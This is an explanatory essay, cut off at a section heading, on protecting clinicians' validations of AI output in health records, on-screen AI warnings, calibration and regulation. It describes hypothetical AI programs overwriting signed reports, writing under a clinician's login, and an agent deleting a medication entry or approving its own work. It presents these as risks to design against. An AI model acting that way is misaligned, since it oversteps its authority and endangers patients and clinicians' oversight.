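A clinician's edits to an AI draft can be a small part of the text. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment, and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average. If software regenerated one of these reports, it could remove the physician's corrections while most of the text looked the same.

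HL7's rules show that lost updates are a familiar engineering problem, but not how often they affect signed clinical reports. A hospital could find out by searching its record system for reports whose text or status changed after signing without a new signature.

### Separate fields for the AI and the clinician

The simplest safeguard is to store the AI's output and the clinician's conclusion in different places. For example, a fracture detector writes to a field called "AI finding", and the radiologist writes to one called "Conclusion". If she agrees with the AI finding, she clicks "accept" to copy it into her field. A later rerun of the detector can then change the AI finding without changing the conclusion she signed.

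This doesn't work if the detector pre-fills "Conclusion" and the radiologist edits it there. The field would contain first the AI's words and then hers, and the next program to write to it might not distinguish between the two.

Notes are harder to divide, because the GP may change three words in a sentence that the AI wrote. The software can keep its original draft and her edited note as separate documents. If she asks for a shorter version, it can shorten her edited text or show a new draft beside it.

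Separate fields also work only if other software reads the right one. If the template for discharge letters takes its text from "AI finding", the patient's GP will receive the detector's finding, even though the radiologist's conclusion is intact in the hospital record. Someone has to check which field is used by every letter, summary and list that draws on the report.

### From draft to final to amended

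A report's status shows other people and programs how far they can rely on it. HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status* defines the FHIR statuses for diagnostic reports in Release 5, the current version of the standard. HL7 members have voted on the draft of Release 6 in a second full ballot. A recent HL7 build still includes the statuses for changes made before and after a report becomes final.

A report is final when it is complete and an authorised person has verified it. An unreviewed AI draft should have the status "partial", which covers incomplete or unverified data. HL7 uses "preliminary" for verified early results, so a detector that labelled its own findings "preliminary" would overstate how much they had been checked.

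The table combines these statuses with a rule about who may cause each change.

| Change | FHIR status afterwards | Who should be able to make it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes a draft | Partial | AI or clinician |
| Someone revises a draft that other staff have already received | Modified | AI or clinician, but the AI must keep the clinician's edits |
| A clinician signs the report | Final | Authorised clinician |
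| A clinician corrects an error in the signed report | Corrected | Authorised clinician, with a new signature |
| A clinician adds to the signed report and leaves the existing text alone | Appended | Authorised clinician, with a new signature |
| A clinician withdraws a report that should never have existed | Entered in error | Authorised clinician |

The last column is a recommendation for hospitals and suppliers, because the FHIR status definitions mostly don't specify who may make a change. "Amended", the general term that covers corrected and appended reports, means only that the report has changed since it was final. If a program rewrote the radiologist's conclusion and set the status to "amended", the report would fit that definition. Readers would know that the report had changed but might assume that the radiologist had changed it.

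### A late job tries to save

Suppose the fracture detector saves "no fracture" as version 3 of a report at 14:00, with the status "partial". At 14:02 another AI program opens version 3 to add a measurement of the angle of the wrist bones, but it runs slowly. At 14:05 the radiologist sees a break in the images, changes the conclusion to "fracture" and signs the report, which becomes version 4 with the status "final".

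At 14:07 the measuring program finishes and sends back its whole copy of the report with the angle added. That copy still contains the conclusion "no fracture". If the server accepts it, version 5 will have the wrong conclusion, the status "partial" and no radiologist's name. Anyone who opens the report will see version 5 first. All four parts of her validation will be gone from that version, although the program was only supposed to add a measurement.

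A version check prevents this. When the program reads the report, the server also sends the report's version number. The program has to include that number in the If-Match line of its request when it saves. Here it gives version 3, but the server now holds version 4. Under HL7's rules, the server rejects the update with error code 412, so the radiologist's report stays as it was.

The check works only if the program sends a version number and the server compares it with the current one. FHIR allows servers to refuse updates that have no version number, but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't require servers to track versions, because many existing systems don't and would be difficult to rebuild. A FHIR server must declare whether it offers no versioning, versioning, or versioning with this check, so a hospital can ask its supplier for that declaration before letting an AI product write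 to the record.

Some health services are stricter. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* requires a version number with every update to a resource on Spine, the system that connects NHS services in England. *Concurrency control*, guidance from GIG Cymru (NHS Wales), tells developers to state which resources need a version number and to refuse any update to them that doesn't include one.

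The same error code can mean different things on different services, which can cause trouble when a supplier reuses its software. On Spine, 412 means that the request had no version number, and 409 means that the number was wrong. In FHIR and in Wales, 412 means that the number is out of date. A programmer working with Spine might reasonably handle a 412 by having the program fetch the current version number and resend the same content. With a server that follows the FHIR or Welsh rules, that program would attach version number 4 to the old "no fracture" report, and the server would accept it.

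### Why a version check is not enough

Even without such a mix-up, a version check only establishes that the program is working from the latest version of the report, not that it has the authority to change the report. Suppose the detector runs again at 14:10. It reads version 4, which contains the radiologist's signed "fracture", analyses the images and again finds no fracture. It then saves this result, giving 4 as the version number. The number is correct, so the server accepts the update.

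The server therefore needs another rule that stops an AI program from changing the clinical content of a report a clinician has signed. HL7's FHIR standard lets servers reject updates that break their own business rules, usually with the code 422. The detector's 14:10 update would then fail even though it included the right version.

The rule has some loopholes to close:

- **Status.** The server has to check the status of the report it already holds. If it checked the incoming copy instead, the detector could get past the rule by sending a report marked "partial". The AI must also be unable to turn a final report back into a draft and then edit it.
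- **Partial edits.** FHIR lets a program send just the changes it wants to make, which is called a patch. The server applies them and then treats the result as an ordinary update, so the same rule should cover both.
- **Replacement.** An AI that can't edit the report might still delete it and create another, or create a second report that appears above it. The system has to block the deletion and keep the signed report in first place.
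- **Identity.** The AI needs its own account. If it writes under the radiologist's login, the server will treat its changes as hers.

When the server refuses the detector's conclusion, it should still keep a record of it, because the conclusion could be right. The server can store it in the AI field or a separate document, linked to version 4 and marked as awaiting review.

The measuring program's angle also belongs in the AI field until the radiologist or a colleague decides to include it in the report. This case is less obvious because the angle might be useful and doesn't contradict her, but if the program added it to her signed report, her name would be attached to a number she had never seen.

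### Keeping the old text and recording who changed it

Each change should create a new version and leave the earlier ones available. If the radiologist corrects "left wrist" to "right wrist" on Tuesday, staff may still need to know what the report said on Monday, when the emergency department put the cast on. FHIR gives each version its own address and doesn't allow anyone to update a past version. However, a server that supports only the current version can reply that an earlier one is not available, so a hospital should also ask whether the server keeps earlier versions.

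Old versions matter especially for notes that AI has drafted, because the practice may already have deleted the recording of the consultation.

Version history shows what changed, but the system also needs provenance, a record of where the data came from, to show who or what changed it. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out how to record provenance for AI. It is a working version that HL7 has not yet authorised for publication, and it changes regularly.

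The guide requires a label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), on every resource that AI has influenced in any way. A system can label the whole report or a single element, such as one diagnosis. An optional Provenance record can add the name and version of the AI, when it ran, what data and instructions it received, and who checked the result. One example in the guide lists an AI system as the author and a human as the verifier.

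An earlier build of the guide recommended the label but did not require it, because it might have adverse effects in some uses. The stricter rule is better for someone reading a report from another hospital, because she can't conclude anything from a missing label if the label is optional.

The AIAST label can't protect a validation, though, because it doesn't show whether a clinician has reviewed the content or how much of it came from AI. The radiologist's report might have started as an AI draft that she checked line by line, and it would have the same label as a finding that nobody has opened. A rule that blocked or trusted content based on the label alone would treat the two alike. To tell them apart, the server has to check the status, and a reader needs the Provenance record, which HL7 leaves optional.

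Staff also need something they can read without opening the technical data. Renner and colleagues suggest a standard sentence for reports that names the AI system, its version and the doctor who validated the document. If software later regenerated the text but kept this sentence, the report would state that the doctor had validated text she had never seen.

For the same reason, a clinician should sign again after any amendment. Her signature applies to the text that was on the screen when she signed. If a colleague amends the text, he signs the new version, and her signature stays on the old one.

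Even a spelling correction needs a new signature, because software can't reliably tell which small changes are harmless. Changing "mcg" to "mg", for example, removes one letter and multiplies the dose by a thousand. Signing again is quick, and few signed reports should need changing.

In many record systems, a signature is a click that stores the clinician's name and the time, so it wouldn't reveal a later change to the text. A digital signature would, because a computer calculates it from the exact characters in the document, and any alteration makes it invalid. This can cause false alarms. For example, a report could fail the check because a server had removed some blank spaces. HL7 notes that servers don't have to preserve formatting and comments in the files they receive, and that this may affect digital signatures.

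### What the imaging standards add

Radiology departments store images and many AI findings in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The organisation IHE publishes profiles, which are detailed instructions for using such standards together. Two of these profiles, both trial versions, are relevant to validation.

IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) describes how to store AI findings and display them with the images. It notes that radiologists expect these findings to supplement the traditional analysis rather than replace it, and it does not change existing ways of writing reports. The profile does not cover recording whether a clinician agrees or disagrees with a finding, but IHE calls this "really important" and suggests DICOM's Verification Flag, which marks whether someone has verified a document, as one way to do it. The profile also leaves open how image archives might show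 or hide unverified findings.

IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) defines how a system records that someone has accepted or rejected each AI result, so that the hospital can send on only the findings that matter clinically. A result can be as small as a single nodule or its measured diameter. Kämmerer's *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (2026) places AIRA in a reporting workflow with IHE's profiles for running AI, storing its results and producing the report.

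Suppose an AI marks five nodules on a lung scan and the radiologist rejects two. IHE's notes on the profile suggest creating a new version of the AI result, with a history that ordinary users can open. Her colleagues would see the three nodules she accepted and could still look up the two she rejected in the history. If she rejected all five, the system could file a rejection note against the whole result.

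Only a human can currently verify a DICOM structured report, the type of file that contains such findings. This is a useful safeguard for hospitals, but it may not last. The AIRA profile already allows machines to assess AI results, and IHE says verification is limited to humans only until DICOM adds devices as verifying observers. In its notes, IHE foresees that a machine could be the verifier once AI is more mature and the law accepts it. IHE also expects the verifier's name to apply to every finding in the new version, regardless of who or what first made it.

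A hospital that relies on "verified" to mean that a doctor has looked could therefore be wrong after a software upgrade. The hospital's own rule would be safer if it required the verifier to be a named, authorised person and checked that this was so.

### Scribes and agents that write to the record

Software that drafts consultation notes, often called an AI scribe, should not be able to change a note after the GP signs it, though it should be able to create a new draft. Before the GP signs, it can add and rearrange text as long as it keeps her edits.

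Scribes convert speech into text, and some also save medications or allergies as separate entries in the record. Each entry needs its own validation. If the scribe wrongly adds "penicillin allergy" to the allergy list, deleting the sentence from the note won't necessarily remove the entry from the list. The GP could sign a correct note and still leave a false allergy in the record, where it may block a prescription years later. The scribe should hold these entries back until the GP has confirmed them.

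HL7 hasn't yet settled how to label such text. It has a separate label for dictated data, whether or not AI transcribed it, but the current build of the transparency guide leaves that label out. Sentences that software only transcribed might therefore carry the same AIAST label as sentences it composed in the same note, even though the composed sentences are more likely to need checking.

Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Renner and colleagues give planning care and managing appointments as examples. An agent that can write to the record is harder to contain than the late job because it normally reads the current version before it acts, so its version number will nearly always be right.

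Suppose a specialist has signed for two doses of the same blood pressure drug, a higher one in the morning and a lower one in the evening. A doctor later asks an agent to tidy the patient's medication list, and the agent deletes the entry for the evening dose as a duplicate. The agent had the latest version of the list and the doctor's permission to work on it, but neither the doctor nor the specialist had decided to stop the evening dose.

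The agent should instead prepare a list of proposed changes, with the current entry beside each one, and the doctor should approve those she agrees with. The system can then save them under her name and record the agent as the source. Approval has to involve something the agent can't do, such as entering the doctor's PIN. Otherwise, an agent that can click "sign" on her screen could approve its own work.

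Zhang and colleagues' reporting tool divides the work similarly. The AI drafts the report but can't approve it or send it to the patient, and the physician edits the text with the relevant charts beside it on the page. The pilot shows that physicians can work this way, but it involved only three physicians and didn't test what happens when software tries to change a report after approval.

An agent would be much less useful if it had to ask for approval of every change. It could reasonably move an unconfirmed appointment or file an incoming letter without asking, because a mistake there wouldn't overwrite anyone's clinical decision and would usually be easy to reverse. Changes to medications, allergies, diagnoses and signed reports need stricter permissions.

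### When new evidence contradicts a signed report

The most serious objection to protecting validations is that some of them are wrong. A new version of the detector may find a fracture that the emergency doctor missed, and the patient may be at home using the broken wrist. If the software can't correct the doctor's report, the rule could appear to put the doctor's authority above the patient's health.

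But he needs a phone call, and changing the report doesn't get him one. The software should notify someone who can act, such as the emergency doctor or, if she has gone home, the doctor on duty. Until someone responds, the signed report should stay in place with a clear notice beside it that a new AI finding awaits review. If nobody responds within a set time, the software should notify someone else. This can be as fast as overwriting the report, and it also alerts a clinician to the problem.

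Large reruns can produce too many notices. Suppose a hospital runs the new detector on 10,000 old X-rays that doctors reported as normal, and it flags 200 of them, of which 20 show real fractures. If each notice went to the original doctor, the 200 notices would be spread among people with no time set aside to review them, and 180 would be false alarms. One radiologist could instead review all 200 X-rays in a planned session, starting with the most recent patients. The hospital should arrange this before it starts the rerun.

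A clinician may also sign something she didn't mean. She might choose "left" instead of "right" from a menu or dictate a report into the wrong patient's file. Software can often detect such a mistake, for example because the image is labelled "right wrist". The best time to prompt her to check is just before she signs. Once she has signed, the software should prompt her to correct the report rather than changing it itself, since the image label could be wrong.

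If the report is in the wrong patient's file, the doctor has to withdraw it rather than correct the wording. The status for this is "entered in error", which means the record should never have existed. The system should still keep the withdrawn text, because HL7 recognises that people may have made decisions based on it. Someone also has to check whether the right patient is still waiting for a result.

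### When two clinicians disagree

Suppose the radiologist signs "fracture", but the emergency doctor examines the patient and doubts it. He shouldn't edit her report, since her name is on it. He can write his own assessment and ask her to look again. If she changes her mind, she amends the report; otherwise, the record should show both opinions, with names and times.

The hospital still has to decide which opinion other staff see first. It might put the radiologist's report first for what the image shows and the treating doctor's assessment first for what to do about it. Software shouldn't decide this by putting the newest entry on top, and especially not by favouring whichever doctor agrees with the AI.

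The system also has to stop clinicians from overwriting each other's work. If two clinicians open the same draft and save it a minute apart, the version check will reject the second save. The system should then show the second clinician both texts and let them combine the two. If it showed an error and discarded ten minutes of typing instead, clinicians would learn to copy their text and paste it over whatever is there.

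### Scores that keep changing

A sepsis score has to change as new readings arrive, so freezing it after a nurse reviews it at 10:00 would be dangerous. Her validation applies to her assessment of the patient at that time. The record can store "reviewed at 10:00, score 62%, no signs of sepsis" as her entry while the score keeps updating in a separate field.

If the score reaches 85% at noon, the system should send a new alert and leave her ten o'clock entry as it was. It shouldn't change the entry to "sepsis suspected", and it shouldn't replace the 62% with 85%, because that would make it look as though she had dismissed a much higher risk.

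Protecting a validation can also make an old assessment look more current than it is. A colleague who sees "no signs of sepsis" displayed prominently might not notice that it is from the previous shift. The display should therefore show when the assessment was made and how much the score has changed since. It can also mark the assessment as due for review after a period the hospital chooses.

### Signed but not read

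Clinicians sometimes sign notes without reviewing them. A GP at the end of a long day may sign 15 AI-drafted notes in two minutes. One of them contains the invented allergy, which now counts as validated by a human although no human has considered it.

The pilot by Zhang and colleagues suggests why clinicians might be tempted to skip reviewing AI drafts. The physicians rated the drafts about equal in quality to their own reports, but they didn't report saving significant time because they felt they had to verify everything. The pilot relied on ratings and did not compare timed sessions. But if careful review does take as long as writing, skipping it is the quickest way for clinicians to benefit from the software.

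One could argue that a note a doctor validated without reading deserves no protection. It is the AI's text with a doctor's name attached, and a better model that fixed a mistake in it would only be correcting another model's output. Protecting the note would preserve the error and make other staff more likely to believe it.

Software can't tell whether a clinician has read a note. A note that was open for eight seconds may have gone unread, or it may be three lines long and written by a doctor who remembers the patient well. If protection depended on reading time, an AI could overwrite the work of fast readers. Other people also rely on a note once it is signed. A pharmacist may already have changed a prescription because of an allergy recorded in it, and if that entry disappeared without notice, nobody would know to change the prescription back.

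So the system should protect the unread note, like any other, from being overwritten. This doesn't require anyone to treat the signature as proof of review. A later program that finds no mention of penicillin in the transcript can flag the discrepancy to the GP, who then has a specific sentence to check.

Most of the fixes apply when the GP signs her notes. The software can prevent her from signing notes she has never opened, leave out any button that signs them all at once, and ask her to confirm new allergies and medications individually. It could also let her file a note as unreviewed, with the status "partial", instead of falsely signing it, so that the next reader knows to check it. Hospital letters sometimes carry a similar label, "dictated but not read".

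## Showing limits and warnings where the result appears

A manual lists all of an AI system's limits, but a doctor reading a result needs to know which ones apply to her patient. If a fracture detector's instructions exclude children, she has to remember the exclusion and notice that the patient is a child, usually while other people are waiting. The software could check this for her, because the image file normally contains the patient's date of birth.

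French guidance on generative AI leaves most of the work of finding a system's limits to the clinician. Valois, Marc and Collignon (2025), in *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare*, advise professionals to ask the developer about known limits before choosing a system, and to check the sources behind what it writes. In their example, a system asked to review Alzheimer's treatments without drawing on current literature could list acetylcholinesterase inhibitors, drugs that a 2017 assessment found too ineffective to keep a place in treatment.

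Asking about limits beforehand is sensible, but the doctor may have forgotten the answer by the time she reads that review. If the software printed the date of its newest source under the text, she could see at once that the review was out of date.

### Fixed limits, case warnings and system notices

Fixed limits are the same for every patient. They include the population the developer intended the system for and the kinds of error it is known to make. Case warnings concern one patient or one input, such as a blurred image. System notices concern the software itself.

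| Message | Example | Where it belongs | When to withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | "Often misses hairline cracks in the small wrist bones" | One line under the finding, with details a click away | Not for this reason alone |
| Case warning | "Only one of two views received" | Directly beside the finding or score | The patient belongs to an excluded group, or the input is too poor to analyse |
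| System notice | "New version since Monday" | At the top of the worklist, and on each result it affects | The system has failed its checks or lost a data feed |

Clinicians soon stop noticing fixed limits because the same line appears every time. Developers can turn many of these limits into case warnings. For example, the software should check the patient's age and show "Not for use in children" only on a child's X-ray.

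When software copies a result elsewhere, it has to copy the case warning too. Suppose a sepsis score of 62% is based on laboratory results that are 20 hours old. If the handover list shows only "62%", the night nurse can't tell from it that the score is based on old results and may be wrong.

System notices should describe a change in clinical terms. "Marks about twice as many small fractures as before" is more useful to a radiologist than a version number. If a hospital finds that its fracture detector has performed badly since a scanner was replaced, a banner on the worklist helps only future patients. Someone also has to flag the results from the affected weeks, because clinicians may still be acting on them.

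### When to show no result

A warning beside a doubtful number helps only if the doctor can disregard the number. The experiments with planted errors suggest that many doctors can't do this reliably. It is safer to show no result when an input makes the result meaningless, or when nobody has validated the system for patients like the one being assessed.

The screen then has to show why the result is missing. An X-ray that the detector never analysed looks the same as one on which it found nothing, unless a message such as "Not analysed: patient under 18" appears where the finding would have been. The sepsis display could replace the old score with "No score since 06:00 (laboratory feed down)".

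Deciding whether to show low-confidence results is harder. Suppose the detector reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 X-rays with the lowest confidence scores. Withholding the results for those 100 would cut the error rate among the displayed results from 5% to 2.2% (20 of 900). It would also hide 70 correct results on X-rays that are probably difficult for doctors too.

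Whether withholding a doubtful result helps depends on how well doctors read those 100 X-rays with and without it. If they read 75 correctly on their own and 80 with the result on screen, withholding it would lead to five fewer correct readings. If they read only 70 correctly with the result, withholding it would lead to five more. A hospital could test this on stored X-rays. It could also let the doctor open a low-confidence result after she has recorded her own reading.

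Withholding results can leave some patients worse served than others. For instance, if the detector gives no result for a third of patients with osteoporosis, those patients lose whatever benefit it brings. The hospital should count withheld results by patient group, and press the supplier to improve or validate the system where the gaps are large.

### What a positive result means when a disease is rare

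Developers usually report sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag). The chance that a flagged patient has the disease also depends on how common the disease is, so it can't be calculated from these two figures alone.

Take a somewhat better sepsis model than the one in the earlier illustration, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it would produce these results:

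| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged patients have sepsis, or 15.5%. The general formula is:

*Share of positive results that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

Here, that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098). A nurse who has heard that the model is "90% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of sepsis. A useful message beside the flag would give her the right figure and something to do:

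> **Sepsis flag.** On this ward, about 15 in 100 flagged patients have sepsis. The latest laboratory results are from 07:40. The model has no information on how the patient looks. He needs to be examined now.

The words "on this ward" matter because the share of flags that are true depends on how common sepsis is there. In a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, about 69% of the same model's flags would be true, with the same sensitivity and specificity. A supplier therefore can't print one figure for every customer. Each hospital has to count its own true and false flags, and it needs a fair number of them to get a precise estimate. If 18 of the first 116 flags were true, the long-run share could plausibly be from 10% to 23%.

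The 15 in 100 is also an average over all flagged patients. A man who is newly confused and breathing fast has a higher chance of sepsis, and one who is sitting up and eating breakfast probably has a lower one. The nurse can start from the average and adjust her estimate up or down after examining the patient.

The two patients with sepsis whom the model missed have no flag, so a message shown beside flags would not cover them. The ward's patient list could instead always display the model's limit, such as "Misses about 1 in 10 patients with sepsis".

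### Whether 62% means 62%

A risk score such as 62% looks like the chance that this particular patient will deteriorate. It can be read that way only if the model is calibrated, which means that its predicted risks match how often the event happens. Of all the patients who get a score of 62%, about 62% should deteriorate, and the same should hold for every other score:

*Probability of the event among patients with score p = p*

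If only 31 of every 100 patients with a score of 62% deteriorate, the model overstates their risk twofold. It may still rank patients correctly, with those at higher risk getting higher scores. A correct ranking is enough to decide whom to see first, but a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against the patient's risk needs the score to be accurate.

Moving a model to a new ward can make it poorly calibrated. Suppose the developer calibrated a sepsis model in a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, and a hospital installs it where 2% do. A score of 62% can be adjusted for the new unit using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The score corresponds to odds of 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or 1.63. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of sepsis are 0.25 in the first unit and 0.0204 in the second, which is 12.25 times lower. Dividing 1.63 by 12.25 gives odds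 of 0.133, so a patient who scores 62% in the new unit has about a 12% chance of sepsis.

So the screen shows 62% for a patient whose real risk is about 12%. This assumes that the model's input data for patients with sepsis is similar in both places, and that the same is true for patients without it. In practice, the hospital would recalibrate the model on its own patients and check it again whenever the mix of patients changed.

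A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 2% of the patients on a ward have the predicted outcome, a model that gives every patient a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the nurse decide whom to examine. A model can also be calibrated across the ward while overstating the risk for younger patients and understating it for older ones, so the hospital has to check the main patient groups separately.

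Checking the scores becomes harder once staff act on them. Patients with high scores get early treatment, which prevents some of them from deteriorating. The model then appears to overstate risk, even though it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. If a hospital lowered the scores in response, it could treat future patients later.

Other confidence figures need the same scrutiny. The "91%" beside a box on an X-ray may only measure how closely the region resembles fractures in the training data. A doctor may read it as the probability of a fracture, which isn't justified unless the developer has checked the figure against confirmed diagnoses. The same applies when a language model's answer includes a phrase like "90% confident".

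Even a calibrated score doesn't show whether the model learned from thousands of similar patients or only a handful. A range, such as "62%, plausibly 40% to 80%", would show the difference, but a busy nurse may find one number easier to act on. A short warning about the case, such as "few similar patients in the training data", may suit her better than a range.

### What European and American rules ask developers to disclose

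Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. Like Article 14, it will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Providers must design a system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear instructions for use. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the measured accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for specific patient groups and the input data the system needs.

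This is a good list of fixed limits, but the instructions are for the deployer, usually the hospital, and Article 13 doesn't require the provider to show any particular limit on the screen. A provider could argue that a sentence about children on page 40 of the manual is enough. A hospital could reply that a doctor can't interpret "fracture, 91%" appropriately if nothing beside it shows that the system excludes her patient. The hospital has the better argument when the software already has the patient's age.

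The FDA's January 2026 guidance covers decision-support software that developers want to keep outside US device regulation. It recommends that they describe the quality of input data the software needs and the groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. These descriptions can go in the labelling, but problems with an individual patient's data should appear in the output.

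Under the FDA's recommendations, therefore, many warnings about individual cases would appear on the screen, while fixed limits could stay in the manual. The agency also cautions against information overload and advises developers to prioritize the information most relevant to the decision, making further detail available as appropriate. A short line beside the result with a link to the rest fits this advice.

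### Model labels, and a US requirement that didn't last

In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their example, for a sepsis model, listed the intended patients, the data the model used and its performance, in a layout like the facts panel on a medicine box. A warnings section advised against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and described when to stop using it.

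The label listed a model's fixed limits in one place, in fairly plain language. Since it described the model in general, it couldn't include a warning about the patient on the screen. Someone also had to update it whenever the model or the hospital's patients changed.

A US rule later required something similar. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who funded the tool, its known risks and how its developer validated it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

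HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists direct display, "drill down" and "link out" as acceptable ways to present the information, so developers could meet the requirement with a page several clicks away from the sepsis score.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the attributes because it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC had estimated that the transparency rules would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it had found no research showing this effect.

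This is weak evidence that nobody used the information. Hospitals and suppliers hold the logs showing who opened it and have little reason to publish them. The developers who reported a lack of interest would also save money if the requirement disappeared. Their complaint about competition was fairer, since the rule applied to certified software but not to other companies selling similar AI.

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Nonalgorithmic argues that clinicians on a night shift were never the main readers of the attributes. The hospital committees that choose AI tools could use them to question a supplier before choosing a tool, and later to compare the supplier's promises with the results. This is plausible, and it would explain how the rule could be useful even if clinicians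 never opened a label.

ONC nevertheless abolished the attributes in its HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that the rule also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, nondiscrimination law and their contracts with customers. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it isn't clear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

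For now, American hospitals that want the information have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. The same contract could require exclusions to appear beside the result.

If clinicians did ignore the attributes, that is a reason to doubt the usefulness of long descriptions a click or more away from the result. It is weak evidence that they would also ignore one relevant sentence beside the score. The rule permitted such a sentence but never required it.

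### Whether explanations and warnings change decisions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

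| AI shown to clinicians | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the clinicians' 11-point loss by only about two points, and that difference could be due to chance. They could highlight areas of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias, but clinicians still had to work out what was wrong with a highlighted area. A plain warning such as "overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80" would have been much easier to use, but the trial didn't test one.

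Some later studies can't settle the question because of their design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In that study, an explanation that only made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI would have improved their accuracy, but it could have reduced accuracy if the advice had been wrong.

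A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then also with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

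Clinicians may still like explanations that don't help them. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images highly for clarity and trust, but the survey didn't measure their decisions. A third study randomly assigned 118 people who weren't medical experts to one of three types of explanation. They preferred counterfactuals, which show how the image would have to differ for the AI to reach another conclusion. Satisfaction and trust are poor measures of safety when the AI may be wrong.

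The trial that put a traffic-light colour beside each ChatGPT recommendation is more encouraging. The colour varied with the quality of the recommendation, so it served as a warning about that case, and a colour needs far less interpretation than a highlighted image. Physicians who saw the colours handled faulty advice better, although the general accuracy figure on their screens may explain part of the improvement.

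These studies don't show whether nurses make better decisions with a calibrated score than with an uncalibrated one, or whether adding a range to the score helps. Calibrating a displayed probability is justified without a trial, because a number that overstates the risk fivefold is wrong. Ranges take up space and attention, so adding them would need evidence from a trial that they help.

### Keeping warnings from becoming boilerplate

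One objection to on-screen warnings is that clinicians will stop reading them. Suppliers have reason to add warnings and little reason to remove them, so a line beside the result could grow into a paragraph that looks the same for every patient. Alert fatigue would then affect the warnings as well as the alerts.

Warnings should be specific, rare and tied to an action. For example, a doctor who reads "Only the front view was received. Get a side view before ruling out a fracture" learns what is missing for this patient and what to do next. A general warning such as "AI results may be inaccurate" is true of every result and gives her nothing to act on.

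A warning is informative if it appears rarely and in the right cases. In the earlier example, the detector made 50 errors in 1,000 X-rays. If every result carried a warning, the doctor would learn from it only that 5% of results are wrong. If only the 100 least certain results carried one, 30% of those would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of the rest, so she would have good reason to slow down when she saw a warning.

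The remaining 20 errors would carry no warning, and she might trust those results more because nothing appeared beside them. Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch some of these errors, but the message would appear more often. A hospital has to set the threshold according to what a missed error would do to the patient, much as it does for sepsis alerts.

The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. High override rates for medication alerts support keeping warnings rare. The traffic-light trial supports varying the message with the case, but it doesn't test rarity because every recommendation had a colour. None of the trials described here compared a specific warning with a general one, or measured whether clinicians still read a warning after a year of routine use.

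A hospital could test this on its own displays by randomly assigning clinicians to see either a specific warning or a general one, then comparing how often each group follows wrong results and rejects correct ones. The test should include results without a warning, to see whether clinicians have become less careful with them. The hospital could also record how often each message appears and what clinicians do next, and remove or rewrite any message that almost never leads to the action it recommends.

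## After a disagreement: records, liability and reuse of the data

Suppose a fracture detector marks a break in a man's wrist and the emergency doctor rejects the finding. Three weeks later the man comes back, still in pain. The hospital will want to know what the software displayed at the first visit and why the doctor disagreed. The software's provider may want the case to improve the detector, and the man's lawyer may want it for a claim. One record can serve all three, but knowing who will read it may affect how freely the doctor disagrees next time.

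### What a useful record holds

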